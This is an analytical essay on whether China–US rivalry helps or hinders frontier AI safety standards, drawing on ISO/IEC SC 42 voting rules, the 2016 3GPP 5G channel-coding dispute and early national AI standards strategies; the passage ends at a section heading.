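# Does competition with China over AI standards help or hinder frontier AI safety standards?

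## How technical standards are made and how rivalry could affect them

A technical standard is a published document of agreed requirements, methods or definitions. For example, standards set the size of bank cards, describe how laboratories test the strength of shipping containers, and explain how organisations should manage their risks. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or contract makes it binding. Committees of engineers, company staff and officials now also write standards for artificial intelligence (AI), and governments that once left such work to industry have begun to treat it as a contest, mainly between China and the United States.

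A small part of this work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the severe harm such models might cause. Rivalry could bring money, experts and political attention to that part. It could also push safety content aside, slow agreement and shut out Chinese experts. How plausible each outcome is depends a good deal on what a government can push through or block under a standards committee's procedures.

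### Who writes standards and how they become binding

The two largest standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva. Their members are countries, each of which votes through a single organisation called its national body. Barrett (2024), in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, counted 171 members in ISO and 89 in the IEC. The US national body, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit, while China's, the Standardization Administration of China, is part of the state's market regulator.

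ISO and the IEC run a joint subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), it had 49 participating members, 26 observing members and more than 800 experts by September 2025. An American chairs it, ANSI provides the secretariat, and China nominated the convenor, or head, of one of the subcommittee's five main working groups.

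ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (a United Nations agency) are universal venues, which any country can join. An allied venue chooses its members by political alignment and leaves China out. Many bodies are neither universal nor allied. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers is a professional association with about 460,000 members, 3GPP is a partnership of regional bodies that writes mobile network specifications, and China's cybersecurity committee TC260 writes standards for China alone.

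Some of the most relevant expertise on frontier AI is outside all of these. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the release of open-weight models, argues that AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models, are the natural leaders on risk thresholds and test methods. The large developers have an industry non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) includes jointly developed, standardised evaluations among the ways these developers could cooperate. ISO lists neither the Forum nor any safety institute as an official partner of SC 42, though their staff could still take part through a national body.

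A voluntary standard becomes binding most clearly through law. A regulator can write it into a rule or, as with European harmonised standards, presume that anyone who follows it complies with the law. Governments can also use procurement requirements, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) groups with taxes and research grants as the "power of the purse". A ministry that buys only from certified suppliers makes the standard compulsory for anyone who wants to sell to it. Private customers can do the same by contract. Such contract terms became easier to write in July 2025, when SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the auditors who certify how organisations manage AI.

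World trade law matters more for the rivalry. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. The Directives that govern ISO and IEC's technical work (ISO/IEC, 2026) list the six principles that decide whether a standard counts as international, including openness. An allied venue would probably fail to meet the openness principle. Its members could still write its standards into their own laws and purchasing rules, but those standards would carry less weight in a trade dispute than an ISO text on which China had voted.

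### From proposal to publication

ISO and the IEC rewrote their procedure in 2026. ISO (2026) told its committees in a letter of 1 May that a single edition of the Directives would apply from 5 October and replace the supplement for joint ISO and IEC work. Everything SC 42 published before that date went through under older rules, which offered several timetables where there is now one. A project today passes through these stages:

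| Stage | What happens | Time | What ends or delays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Experts explore a subject too immature for a timetable | 24 months at most | No formal proposal by then: automatic cancellation |
| Proposal | Participating members vote on starting the project | 12 weeks, or 8 | Less than two-thirds in favour, or too few countries offering experts |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No set length | No consensus in the group |
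| Committee | National bodies comment and the chair judges consensus | 8 to 16 weeks a round | Unresolved technical objections |
| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote | 12 weeks | Less than two-thirds of participating members in favour, or more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies may vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same two tests |
| Publication | ISO and the IEC correct and issue the text | Within 6 weeks | |

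The three ballots and one round of comments take 38 weeks at the default settings, not counting drafting. ISO and the IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. At least one prominent standard also took about three years under the old rules. SC 42 approved its project for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and the standard came out 38 months later.

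Some drafts can move through the process faster. A chair can skip the committee stage if the experts already agree, and a draft that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication. If experts cannot settle the technical issues in time, the committee can publish a Technical Specification and leave the full standard for later. This option suits frontier AI because test methods are still changing. Even so, *Beyond the Binary* calls ISO's processes "sluggish" compared with the pace of advanced AI and recommends interim measures.

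### Whether one country can stop a standard

Suppose 30 participating countries vote on an enquiry draft and nobody else does. At least two-thirds of them must vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. The first rule allows ten votes against, but the second allows only seven, so a draft with 22 votes in favour and 8 against would fail. A country that wants to block the draft therefore needs seven others to vote against it too.

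The number of negative votes needed to block a draft depends on how many national bodies vote. Abstentions do not count, so if ten of the 30 abstain, six negative votes out of 20 are enough. National bodies outside the committee may also vote at this stage. If ten of them vote and all vote yes, the total rises to 40 and the blocking number to eleven. Outside bodies can also block a draft that all 30 participating members support, since eleven negative votes would be more than a quarter of the 41 cast. A negative vote counts only if technical comments come with it, so a government cannot simply register political displeasure. If a draft is defeated, the chair can send out a revised version for another vote, return the draft to the committee or turn it into a Technical Specification.

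Before the enquiry vote, the chair decides whether the committee has reached consensus, and ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". A lone objector can still delay the committee. One participating member can force a formal vote on a question the secretariat had hoped to pass without objection, two can send a disputed draft to a meeting, and a country that loses can appeal.

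Keeping a subject off the work programme is easier than defeating a finished text. If 30 votes are cast on a proposal, eleven against are enough to reject it. In a committee the size of SC 42, at least five of the countries in favour must also name experts for the work, so a proposal can fail even if no country opposes it. Once work begins, the people who draft and chair have much of the influence because they decide which objections are substantial, although the Directives require them to set aside their national positions and the chair has no vote.

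### What a frontier AI safety standard would specify

A frontier AI safety standard is a standard for finding, measuring or limiting severe risks from frontier AI, such as weapons misuse, cyberattack or loss of human control. Most AI standards have other purposes. SC 42's output for the year to September 2025 covers data quality, bias, explainability, impact assessment, environmental sustainability and management system audits. Some of these relate to safety in a broad sense, but none is a test for dangerous capabilities.

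A hypothetical standard of this kind on autonomous cyberattack would name the version of the model under test and require testers to switch off its refusals, so that they don't hide what the model can do. It would specify the tools, amount of computing power and number of attempts allowed, and describe the sealed network in which the test runs. It would set a threshold, such as full control of a defended test network in 2 of 20 attempts, and list the safeguards a developer must have in place before releasing a model that crosses it. It would also specify when to test again, for instance after further training. A management system standard on the same subject would require the developer to have a process for assessing cyber risk, but would let the developer choose the test and the threshold.

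*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recommends starting from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, and finds that the application of established risk management to frontier AI is still limited. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) contrasts the car industry, which has ISO 26262 for the functional safety of vehicles, with frontier AI, which lacks relevant standards. SC 42 has, however, started projects on incident reporting, risks in generative AI and the testing of AI systems. The committee's plan also lists artificial general intelligence as a "potential" topic five or more years away, under the working group with the Chinese convenor.

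### Four channels: resources, content, speed and participation

Rivalry could change the **resources** that go into standards work. A government that fears falling behind may pay for experts' time, travel and test laboratories, which could help because a severe-risk project cannot start until five countries supply people. The danger is that the money goes to whatever is easiest to count. Barrett reports that China has offered companies tax credits or subsidies according to the number of experts they send or proposals they submit, which rewards volume. Ordinary participation measures have the same weakness. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance index, draws on SC 42 membership lists and looks for published national AI standards, and a country could do well on both without working on severe risk. A better measure is the number of experts and funded test programmes on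 severe-risk projects before and after a government starts presenting standards work as a contest between countries. If total spending rises but that number stays flat, the extra money is going to other work.

Rivalry could also either strengthen or weaken the **content** of standards. Fear of another country's hackers or weapons programmes might put misuse on the agenda, and each side might want to write the more credible test. But delegations might instead focus on clauses that favour their own companies, or trade away thresholds until only general wording that nobody opposes is left. Researchers could look for evidence by checking whether test conditions and thresholds survive from the working draft to the published text, and what reasons national bodies gave for removing them. Those reasons are recorded because negative votes need technical comments, but SC 42 keeps its working documents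 behind a login. Barrett asks standards bodies to publish more about votes, proposals and contributions, partly so that researchers can see how states influence them.

Rivalry could increase the **speed** of standards work if each side keeps to deadlines in order to publish first, though this is a gain only if the published text has safety content. It could also slow the work if rivals vote against each other's drafts, reopen settled questions and write duplicate standards in separate venues. A fair test would compare the months between stages for politically contested and uncontested projects in the same committee over the same years. Recorded dissent would help to explain any differences. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) notes that each resolution passed unanimously unless marked otherwise, so a pattern of marked resolutions on Chinese or American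 projects would be a sign of obstruction.

Any exclusion would show up in **participation**. Competition might lead both countries to send more people, since neither wants to leave the drafting to the other. It might also separate them, through allied venues, travel restrictions or uncertainty about what an expert may lawfully discuss. Because of that uncertainty, Barrett recommends that governments give experts clearer instructions on technologies with military uses. Both countries have remained formal members so far. For the May 2026 meeting of SC 42's parent committee in São Paulo, ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed China, Russia and the United States among the participating members. But a country can remain a member without sending anyone who knows the subject. It would be stronger evidence if people who build or test frontier models in China and the United States worked on the same drafts. Convergence,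 meaning growing similarity between standards written separately, would suggest that ideas still spread between countries even when their experts don't meet.

### Why the effect of rivalry is hard to isolate

If a proposal for a standard cyberattack test failed in SC 42, the ballot and its technical comments might not show why. Rival governments may have voted it down, developers may have lobbied several delegations against a costly obligation, or experts may have concluded, rightly, that nobody yet knows how to run the test reliably. The record could look the same in all three cases. If a national body never submits a proposal because it expects opposition or its companies object, there is no ballot at all.

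Company influence is especially hard to separate from national influence. Barrett points out that one multinational can pay for experts in the delegations of several countries. In SC 42, for example, Marta Janczarski holds the post of convenor of the working group on foundational standards for Ireland, and Faveri and colleagues list her as a national standards officer at Microsoft. This is not evidence of impropriety, since experts need an employer and the Directives require convenors to act internationally. But a count of votes or posts by country will miss some of the influence companies have.

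Growth in Chinese participation is weak evidence of rivalry for a similar reason. China would probably have gained many of its leadership posts in ISO without a technology contest, although nobody can test this. Barrett found that these posts rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, and he attributes the rise mostly to China's economic growth and innovation. Members of the OECD, the organisation of mainly wealthy economies, still held 84 per cent of the posts in 2023. He concluded that any capture of the two bodies was "yet to become apparent".

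Comparisons can help show whether rivalry is delaying standards for severe risks. If those projects stall while other politically contested projects in SC 42 advance, the likelier cause is immature science or commercial resistance. If work slows just after a government changes policy, and only on projects the policy affects, rivalry is the better explanation. Europe is another useful comparison, because China has no vote in the European standards bodies, while developers' interests and the gaps in the science are much the same. A long delay there would show that AI standards can run late without rivalry between the United States and China.

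## 2016–2020: The dispute over 5G standards at 3GPP

Barrett writes that worry about governments bending technical standards to national ends began with 5G in the 2010s. 5G therefore offers the longest record of how rivalry between China and the United States affects a standard. The best-documented dispute took place in 2016 at 3GPP, the mobile network partnership. It concerned a narrow question, how phones and masts repair garbled signals, but became a national scandal in China two years later.

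### How 3GPP decides

Seven standards organisations (two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, India, Korea and the United States) jointly own 3GPP's specifications, and a company that belongs to one of them can join the technical work. Countries are not members. The rulebook of 3GPP (2022), a later edition than the one in force during the dispute, gives each voting member one vote, whereas ISO gives each country one vote. On paper, a Huawei engineer therefore represents Huawei rather than China, and Huawei can win a German operator's support without asking the German government. The 3GPP rule favours large corporate groups, which can hold several memberships and so several votes.

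Committees first look for consensus, often through an informal show of hands. If that fails, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71 per cent of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. If 100 companies vote, 30 can block a proposal, which is close to the blocking share in ISO. A committee that cannot agree may also record a "working agreement", a tentative decision that lets the work continue.

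A company gets a vote only after its delegates have attended two meetings of a group, and loses it after missing three in a row. The rules treat attendance in person as the norm, so a company can lose its vote, as well as its chance to take part in discussions, because of visa refusals or legal doubts about who may talk to whom. Another rule keeps some political arguments out of meetings. If a country's regulations require a particular option, the specifications must include it, and the technical groups should not debate whether it belongs there.

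### What the two codes do

Radio signals arrive with errors. The sender therefore adds extra bits calculated from the message, and the receiver uses them to correct the errors. This method is called a channel code, and both ends must use the same one.

A low-density parity-check (LDPC) code arranges the bits in many small overlapping groups, each of which must add up to an even number. The receiver checks the groups, revises its estimates of the doubtful bits and repeats until every sum is even. A chip can run these checks in parallel, which suits long blocks of data at high speed. A polar code mixes the bits so that, when the receiver decodes them one after another, some positions are almost sure to be read correctly and others are close to noise. The sender puts the message in the good positions and fills the bad ones with values fixed in advance at both ends. Decoding in sequence is harder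 to speed up, but polar codes perform well on short messages.

Neither code began as a national project. Robert Gallager of MIT proposed LDPC in 1962, according to *An Overview of Low latency for Wireless Communications* (2021). Erdal Arıkan, a professor in Turkey, invented polar codes, and Huawei first saw his paper on 24 July 2008, according to *Huawei's Eric Xu* (2018), the text of a speech by one of the company's chairmen. The codes got their national labels later, from the companies that had invested in them. Qualcomm led the LDPC camp and Huawei led the polar camp. A third candidate, the turbo code, dated from 1993 and was already used in 4G phones.

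3GPP had to choose a code for each of two channels. The data channel carries content such as web pages and video, mostly in long blocks. The control channel carries brief instructions, such as when a phone should transmit and on which frequencies. Both choices were for mobile broadband, the first planned use of 5G.

### Gothenburg, Lisbon and Reno

As far as the meeting documents show, the "votes" later reported in the press were lists of companies supporting a proposal. At Gothenburg in August 2016, 24 companies supported LDPC for the data channel, six of them Chinese (ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Potevio and Xinwei). China Mobile and China Unicom supported Huawei's proposal to keep polar codes in contention, but so did Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telecom Italia. Ericsson, LG and CATT, a Chinese state-owned research group, wanted turbo codes at lower speeds. At this point, a company's nationality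 was a weak predictor of its position.

The chair postponed the choice of channel code to the next meeting. In his notes, he asked companies to supply remaining details "especially focusing on LDPC", which was well ahead by then. *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (AccelerComm, Ericsson and others, 2016) reproduces the notes.

At Lisbon in October the companies regrouped around combinations of codes:

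| Proposal for the data channel | Names | Supporters included |
|---|---|---|
| LDPC alone | 29 | Samsung, Qualcomm, Nokia, Intel, Verizon, Lenovo, Motorola Mobility |
| LDPC for long blocks, polar for short ones | 33 | Huawei, ZTE, Xiaomi, MediaTek, InterDigital, Deutsche Telekom, Telus |
| LDPC together with turbo | 8 | Ericsson, LG, NEC, Orange, Sony, AccelerComm |

All six Chinese companies that had backed LDPC in August were now on the joint list with Huawei, and 17 of its 33 names were companies or institutes from mainland China. This is the best evidence from the time that national loyalty, or pressure, affected positions. It isn't proof, because the joint proposal still gave LDPC the long blocks, where its advantage was clearest, and MediaTek of Taiwan and InterDigital of the United States had made the same move. In its own papers at both meetings, ZTE had found LDPC better than polar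 and turbo codes in hardware, but it still accepted polar for short blocks.

The lists also show why nobody could simply outvote the others. They contain 64 different names, because Sony and five Indian organisations signed two proposals each. If all 64 had voted, a proposal would have needed 46 votes, and the longest list had 33. Nineteen votes would have been enough to block, so either of the two big camps could have stopped the other. (The real voting list was surely different, but probably not different enough to give anyone 71 per cent.)

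Much of the argument was about engineering. Supporters of polar codes had claimed in August that, for blocks of 80 to 1,000 bits, their code outperformed LDPC by up to 1 decibel, which means the same reliability with about a fifth less signal power. *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), the response from AccelerComm, Ericsson and other supporters of turbo codes, cited the group's previously agreed observations that polar codes had no commercial implementations yet and that there were concerns about how much chip area and energy their decoders would need ("WF" stands for "way forward", the industry's term for a proposed decision). When the meeting considered using a single code for all data, only Huawei was listed as supporting polar codes.

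The meeting chose LDPC for data blocks above a certain length, which the group would fix somewhere between 128 and 1,024 bits, and kept all three codes as candidates for shorter blocks. It did not choose a code for the control channel, where polar's rival was the convolutional code already used in 4G. In August, Ericsson, Nokia and LG had argued that the convolutional code did best on messages of 10 to 100 bits, while Huawei, Vodafone, MediaTek and others had claimed a 1.5 decibel gain for polar at equal complexity.

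In the last round, at Reno, Nevada, in November, 3GPP chose LDPC for the short data blocks as well, and polar codes for the control channel. *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), a report from the meeting by the consultancy Signals Research Group, calls the result "an agreement of sorts" and mentions record attendance at 3GPP. The outcome may partly have been a bargain in which each camp got a channel, but it also matches what the codes are good at. The supporter lists cannot show which consideration decided it.

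### One specification, five weeks late

Rivalry caused little delay. The August plan was to choose the data code in October, but the choice for short blocks slipped five weeks, to November. Xu dates the first 5G radio specifications, for masts that still relied on a 4G core network, to December 2017, and those for independent 5G networks to 14 June 2018. Companies with patents to protect would have fought over the code whatever their nationality, so rivalry between countries can't explain the whole five-week delay.

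5G has a single global specification, which contains both LDPC and polar codes. Third-generation networks, by contrast, had used several incompatible radio systems, including a Chinese one and another developed by a separate partnership, 3GPP2. The settlement has lasted. ZTE's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026), a working draft by the company moderating the discussion, records that the 6G study takes the same two codes as its starting point.

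The dispute over coding did not spread to the rest of the agenda either. The official document list for the Lisbon meeting (3GPP, 2016) lists Huawei and Qualcomm as joint sponsors of proposals that same week on how a phone first contacts the network and on the design of the downlink control channel.

### How Lenovo's choice became a scandal

Caixin's *China Finds Place at Global Tech Table with 5G Win* (2016) already framed 5G standards as a competition, but in a celebratory tone, presenting the Reno result as an advance for Beijing's ambitions in global standards. The mood was very different in May 2018, when a post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, pointed out that Lenovo, the Beijing computer maker, had supported the code led by Qualcomm even though a Huawei alternative was available.

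The information seems to have been public for a year and a half, as TechNode (2018) noted, but the old choice about error correction came to look disloyal after the United States cut ZTE off from American components. Caixin's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018) reported that ZTE had suspended its main operations, and quoted an observer in the *People's Daily* who said the affair had exposed China's overreliance on foreign technology.

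Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, came out of retirement to respond. In a letter of 16 May, he and two senior executives said that Lenovo had backed LDPC in the first round but polar codes at Reno. By their account, it chose polar codes after weighing China's overall industrial development, although it had very little polar-code technology of its own. Sixth Tone's *China’s Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash* quotes Liu as agreeing with Huawei's founder that Chinese companies should be "united and not torn apart by outsiders". Huawei confirmed Lenovo's support in the second round in a statement.

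Others defended Lenovo on the opposite ground, that standards work is not about nations. A Beijing News comment carried by China Daily (2018) called the discussions purely technical and said that Lenovo had first voted in line with the technology and patents it already held. China Policy's *global 5G standards* summarises a similar argument from Huang Ying, a Lenovo vice president, who said that many other Chinese companies had also backed LDPC. She was right about the Gothenburg meeting, but at Lisbon the only mainland backers of LDPC alone were Lenovo, with its subsidiary Motorola Mobility, and Nokia's joint venture in Shanghai.

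The accusation was weak. The South China Morning Post pointed out that the disputed choice covered only part of one standard. Lenovo also could not have changed the choice, because its two names would have brought the joint list at Lisbon to only 35 of 64, and the list needed 46.

Liu wrote his letter under attack and had every reason to stress patriotism, so it is better evidence about 2018 than about 2016. By 2018, a private company thought it had to show that it had put the nation first in a technical committee. China Policy warns in its summary that this politicisation leaves companies less room to decide on commercial grounds. If so, the harm would be hard to see in later meeting records, because a delegate who followed the national line for fear of a similar backlash would still give technical reasons for it.

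### Why contributions, posts and patents are poor measures

After the coding dispute, people who wanted to know how much control China had gained over 5G mostly counted documents submitted to 3GPP, chairs held, and patents declared. Barrett reports that researchers at several American policy institutes see a core risk in how policymakers interpret such assessments of influence. The Lisbon records illustrate this risk.

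The document list for that week spans 2,377 numbers and gives each document's title and sponsors, which makes it easy to count them by company. CATT has an unbroken run of 83 documents, and Huawei's first run has 75, most of them filed with its chip subsidiary HiSilicon. ZTE's first run has 37 and Ericsson's has 11. These counts are partial, because companies filed more papers later in the list, but any ranking would start from counts like these. None of Huawei's 75 documents concerns the 5G coding dispute, and most propose refinements to 4G. Five of CATT's 83 deal with coding, and two of those promote fast decoders for the turbo code, which 3GPP dropped.

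The numbering also inflates the count, because 3GPP gives each revised document a new number. A company that has to rewrite a proposal after objections therefore appears more active than one whose text passes the first time. A Qualcomm clarification of one technical value appears three times in the Lisbon list, and two other numbers are void. Most importantly, the list does not show which proposals the group accepted. Huawei could rank as the most influential company by document count in a week when it lost the argument over long data blocks.

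Counts of leadership posts are hard to interpret for a different reason. Under the current rules, successive chairs of a group should come from different regions and companies, and so should a chair and the vice-chairs serving at the same time. The partnership's coordinating body can refuse an elected candidate if there is a severe geographical imbalance. A rise in the number of Chinese chairs therefore partly reflects rotation. Chairs have some influence over the agenda and over when to call for consensus, but the rules require them to be impartial. The channel coding session at Lisbon had a chair from Nokia, which had signed the LDPC proposal. Someone counting posts might credit Nokia with the result, but LDPC already had the most support two months earlier.

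Patent counts may be the most misleading of the three. Companies declare which of their patents they believe a standard might require, and 3GPP's partner organisations register the declarations without checking that each patent is essential. A company that fails to declare a patent may have trouble collecting royalties later, so it has good reason to declare any patent that might qualify, sometimes before the standard's text is final. By 2020 Huawei led several counts of declared 5G patents, but a single patent on a step that every phone must perform can be worth more than hundreds on optional features. A company may also back a technology because it already holds patents on it. If Lenovo first backed LDPC for that reason, counting its patents would not show that it influenced the standard.

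Tracing particular ideas into the published standard is a sounder method than counting proposals. Polar coding, which Huawei backed, is used in the control channel of every 5G phone, over the objections of companies that preferred the older code. Its adoption shows that Huawei had real influence on that part of the system. Tracing thousands of proposals this way takes far more work than counting them, which is presumably why the counts are popular.

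### Where the security question went

The coding dispute was about performance and patents, but the fear that came to dominate Western policy on 5G was that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on networks or shut them down.

3GPP dealt with some of the security of 5G. Its security group, which included Chinese companies, specified how a phone and a network prove their identity to each other and how they encrypt traffic. It also introduced encryption for the subscriber's permanent identifier, which earlier generations could send over the air unprotected, and wrote security tests for network equipment. Rivals can do all of this work together because any competent laboratory can check whether equipment follows the specifications.

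No technical specification could settle whether Beijing might order a supplier to hide a flaw in a software update. Governments discussed that question in groups without China. In May 2019, the Czech government hosted officials from about 30 countries, mostly EU or NATO members and other US partners. The chair's nonbinding statement, known as the Prague Proposals, advised governments to consider a supplier's legal and political environment, including the influence another state might have over the supplier.

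The EU turned the same idea into policy in January 2020 with its toolbox for 5G security. Member states agreed to assess each supplier's risk profile and restrict those they judged high-risk, including by excluding them from sensitive parts of the network, such as the core, where necessary. They also agreed to reduce dependence on any single supplier. The toolbox did not name China or Huawei. It also called for governments to ensure that operators used the security features in 3GPP's specifications, so the European measures built on the common standard rather than replacing it.

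Rivalry disrupted standards meetings in one respect. After the United States put Huawei on its export blacklist in May 2019, some American companies held back in these meetings because they were unsure what they could lawfully discuss, until the Commerce Department issued an exemption in June 2020. This harmed the shared forum and put the American side at a disadvantage, but the standard stayed open to both countries throughout.

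### How far the comparison with AI holds

5G shows that companies from rival countries can agree on a demanding technical standard under political pressure. Whether the same could happen with AI depends partly on why they agreed.

The first reason was interoperability. A phone that uses one code cannot communicate with a mast that uses another, so a company that left with its own code would have had a product that didn't work abroad. The need to connect also enforces the standard after it is adopted, because a device that doesn't follow it can't connect. Nothing similar enforces frontier AI safety tests. An American developer and a Chinese one could test their models for cyberattack skills in completely different ways, or not test at all, and both models would run normally, even if the lack of adequate testing could later harm other people.

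The second reason was money. The owner of an essential patent can collect a royalty on every phone sold, and a single world standard creates the largest possible market. Those royalties pay for the engineers who write hundreds of papers for one meeting. Nobody collects a royalty when a developer tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Auditors and sellers of testing tools might earn something from a common method, but much less than patent owners earn from mobile phones. An AI committee could therefore have the same national rivalry as 3GPP with much less private money to fund the work.

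Some of the incentives behind shared 5G standards also apply to AI safety tests. A developer that sells in several countries would rather run one evaluation that every regulator accepts than a separate one for each country. A shared test would also make it easier for governments to compare models and notice when a foreign one had become dangerous. But the saving depends on developers selling in the same markets, and the leading American developers do not offer their frontier models in mainland China. Chinese companies that release open-weight models abroad have more to gain from a test that foreign regulators recognise.

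AI risk thresholds are harder to standardize than 5G. A company that adopts the 5G standard benefits from its own compliance because its phones work, whereas a developer that stops at a capability threshold bears the burden itself while much of the benefit goes to other people, including those in the rival country. Each government would like the other side's developers to respect the limit but has a weaker interest in holding back its own. The shared risk is a real reason to agree, but it does not reward individual companies for complying.

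The Lisbon and Reno compromise is also difficult to copy. 3GPP could use LDPC for one channel and polar codes for another, so each camp got part of what it wanted. A safety threshold can't be split this way, and a midpoint between two proposals may not protect against any specific risk. Tests are easier to divide, since a standard could include one method from each side, or cover cyberattack first and leave biological risks for later. 3GPP's rule on regional regulations suggests that the committee could also agree on how to run a test and report the score, and let each country set the score at which its own law applies. That would be a modest standard, but it would let a regulator in one country interpret a test result from another.

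Two more differences weaken the analogy. 3GPP publishes its proposals, and rival engineers could check each other's simulations, but a detailed test for weapons knowledge may be dangerous to publish, and it loses value if developers train their models on the questions. Companies also vote for themselves at 3GPP, so Deutsche Telekom could back Huawei while other European companies opposed it. In SC 42, companies act through national bodies, so a dispute between developers is more likely to look like a dispute between countries.

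The history of 5G security is a less reassuring precedent for frontier AI. The rivals kept a common protocol and dealt with trust elsewhere. This did little harm to the standard, because a radio link works the same way whoever built the mast. Much more of the content of an AI safety standard depends on trust. Testers can use a shared method to measure how well a model attacks a test network, but they can't use it to confirm that the developer tested its strongest version, kept the safeguards on after release or reported its failures honestly. If governments discuss those matters only with their allies, the common standard may keep its definitions and test procedures but lose most of its obligations.

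## 2017–2022: AI standards become part of national strategy

With AI standards, the politics came before the engineering, whereas the public row over 5G coding broke out long after engineers had settled the question. In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in several fields of AI by 2030. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) counts 24 uses of the Chinese word for "standards" in the plan, against 26 of the word for "policy". ISO and the IEC created their AI committee, SC 42, three months after the plan was published. By early 2022, China, the United States and the European Union all had official standards strategies, and each justified its strategy partly on the grounds that other governments were already working on standards.

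### The first posts in SC 42

A committee's secretariat has considerable behind-the-scenes influence, because members often lack the staff to follow everything. Ding and colleagues cite people familiar with the process who said the election for SC 42's secretariat was hotly contested. ANSI, the American national body, won it. Beijing hosted the first meeting in April 2018, and Wael Diab, a senior director at Huawei, became chair, which Ding and colleagues describe as a consolation of sorts for China.

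It is doubtful that Diab's post as chair should count as a gain for China. He worked for a Chinese company, but ANSI, the American standards body, nominated him because it held the secretariat, which nominates the chair in ISO and IEC committees. A count of posts by country could therefore assign his to either China or the United States.

SC 42 had 19 full members when it met in Beijing. It set up a working group on foundational standards and three study groups, on computational approaches, trustworthiness and use cases. Liu Yuli, an official of the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), became convenor of the group on computational approaches. CESI belongs to China's industry ministry and had coordinated the large Chinese delegation, which included Tencent, Huawei and SenseTime. The delegation's proposals dealt with how to represent neural networks, compress models and build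 knowledge maps, which are matters of efficiency and compatibility. Questions closer to safety went to the trustworthiness group. Chinese media nevertheless celebrated Liu's appointment as a gain in the country's "right to speak", the usual official phrase for influence over international rules.

### Safety in the Chinese strategy

The delegation brought CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018), published in January with contributions from more than 30 organisations, including the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. The white paper noted that the United States, the EU and Japan already had policies on AI standards, and justified China's effort as a way of "seizing a new round of technology dominance". Ding and colleagues identify other motives: companies with patents in a standard collect royalties, Chinese officials remembered having little say over the rules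 of the early internet, and a well-publicised accident with a service robot could turn the public against the technology.

Safety was among the reasons. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the white paper's diagram of future standards has a category for *anquan* and ethics that spans all the technical layers. DigiChina's *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (2018) include a section on safety, ethics and privacy. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, quotes the white paper's recommendation for international cooperation on universal principles and standards "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence technology".

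The white paper lists 23 standards as urgent. Cihon describes the 23 national projects then under way as focused on platforms and on technologies such as language processing, biometrics and computer vision. An appendix lists about 200 AI-related standards, published or planned. ISO and the IEC were adopting 20 of them, 19 on biometrics and one on robots.

Safety received somewhat more attention over the next two years. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* (2019), a Chinese document translated by CSET, an American research centre, deals entirely with threats to and from AI systems and proposes a framework of security standards. The Standardization Administration of China and several ministries then issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020). According to a summary by SESEC, a European project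 that follows Chinese standardisation, the guidelines divide the national system into eight parts, the eighth being security and ethics. The most detailed parts are on language processing and speech.

In October 2021, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the national strategy, an outline for standardisation across the whole economy. It presents standards as technical support for economic activity and social development, and names AI, quantum information and biotechnology as fields for research. The safety standards it calls for are for things like driverless vehicles and biomedical research. Foreign commentators, who had called the awaited document "China Standards 2035", expected a plan to export Chinese standards. The outline does aim for more Chinese influence abroad, but one of its few numerical targets was for China to adopt international standards at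 home, converting more than 85 per cent of them into national standards by 2025.

### The American plan of 2019

In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on "maintaining American leadership" in AI. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to write a plan for government involvement in AI standards. The press read the order as a response to China. Axios' *The global race between China and U.S. to set the rules*, published that July, described the two countries as rivals competing over a technology that might decide the balance between authoritarian and democratic power.

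NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), the plan that followed in August, has a calmer tone. It justifies the effort by AI's importance to "the future of the U.S. economy and national security". Its main argument comes closest to mentioning China when it remarks that some governments manage standards centrally and use them for industrial policy, sometimes "at the expense of a competitive, open marketplace". It tells agencies to favour standards work that is open, inclusive and consensus-based, and warns against standards that act as trade barriers. An agency that followed this advice would have preferred SC 42 to an allied venue.

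Safety is one of the plan's nine areas of focus, but NIST judged that standards for AI safety, risk management and parts of trustworthiness were still "in their formative stages" and would benefit from research first. It also warned that premature standards can be unfit for use. This judgement was reasonable in 2019, and it meant the immediate standards work would be on terminology, data, metrics and performance testing.

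Cihon records that the Obama administration's 2016 research plan had already included safety among ten areas for AI standards, so China was not the reason safety got onto the American list. The 2019 order added a responsible agency and a deadline.

### Facial recognition at the ITU

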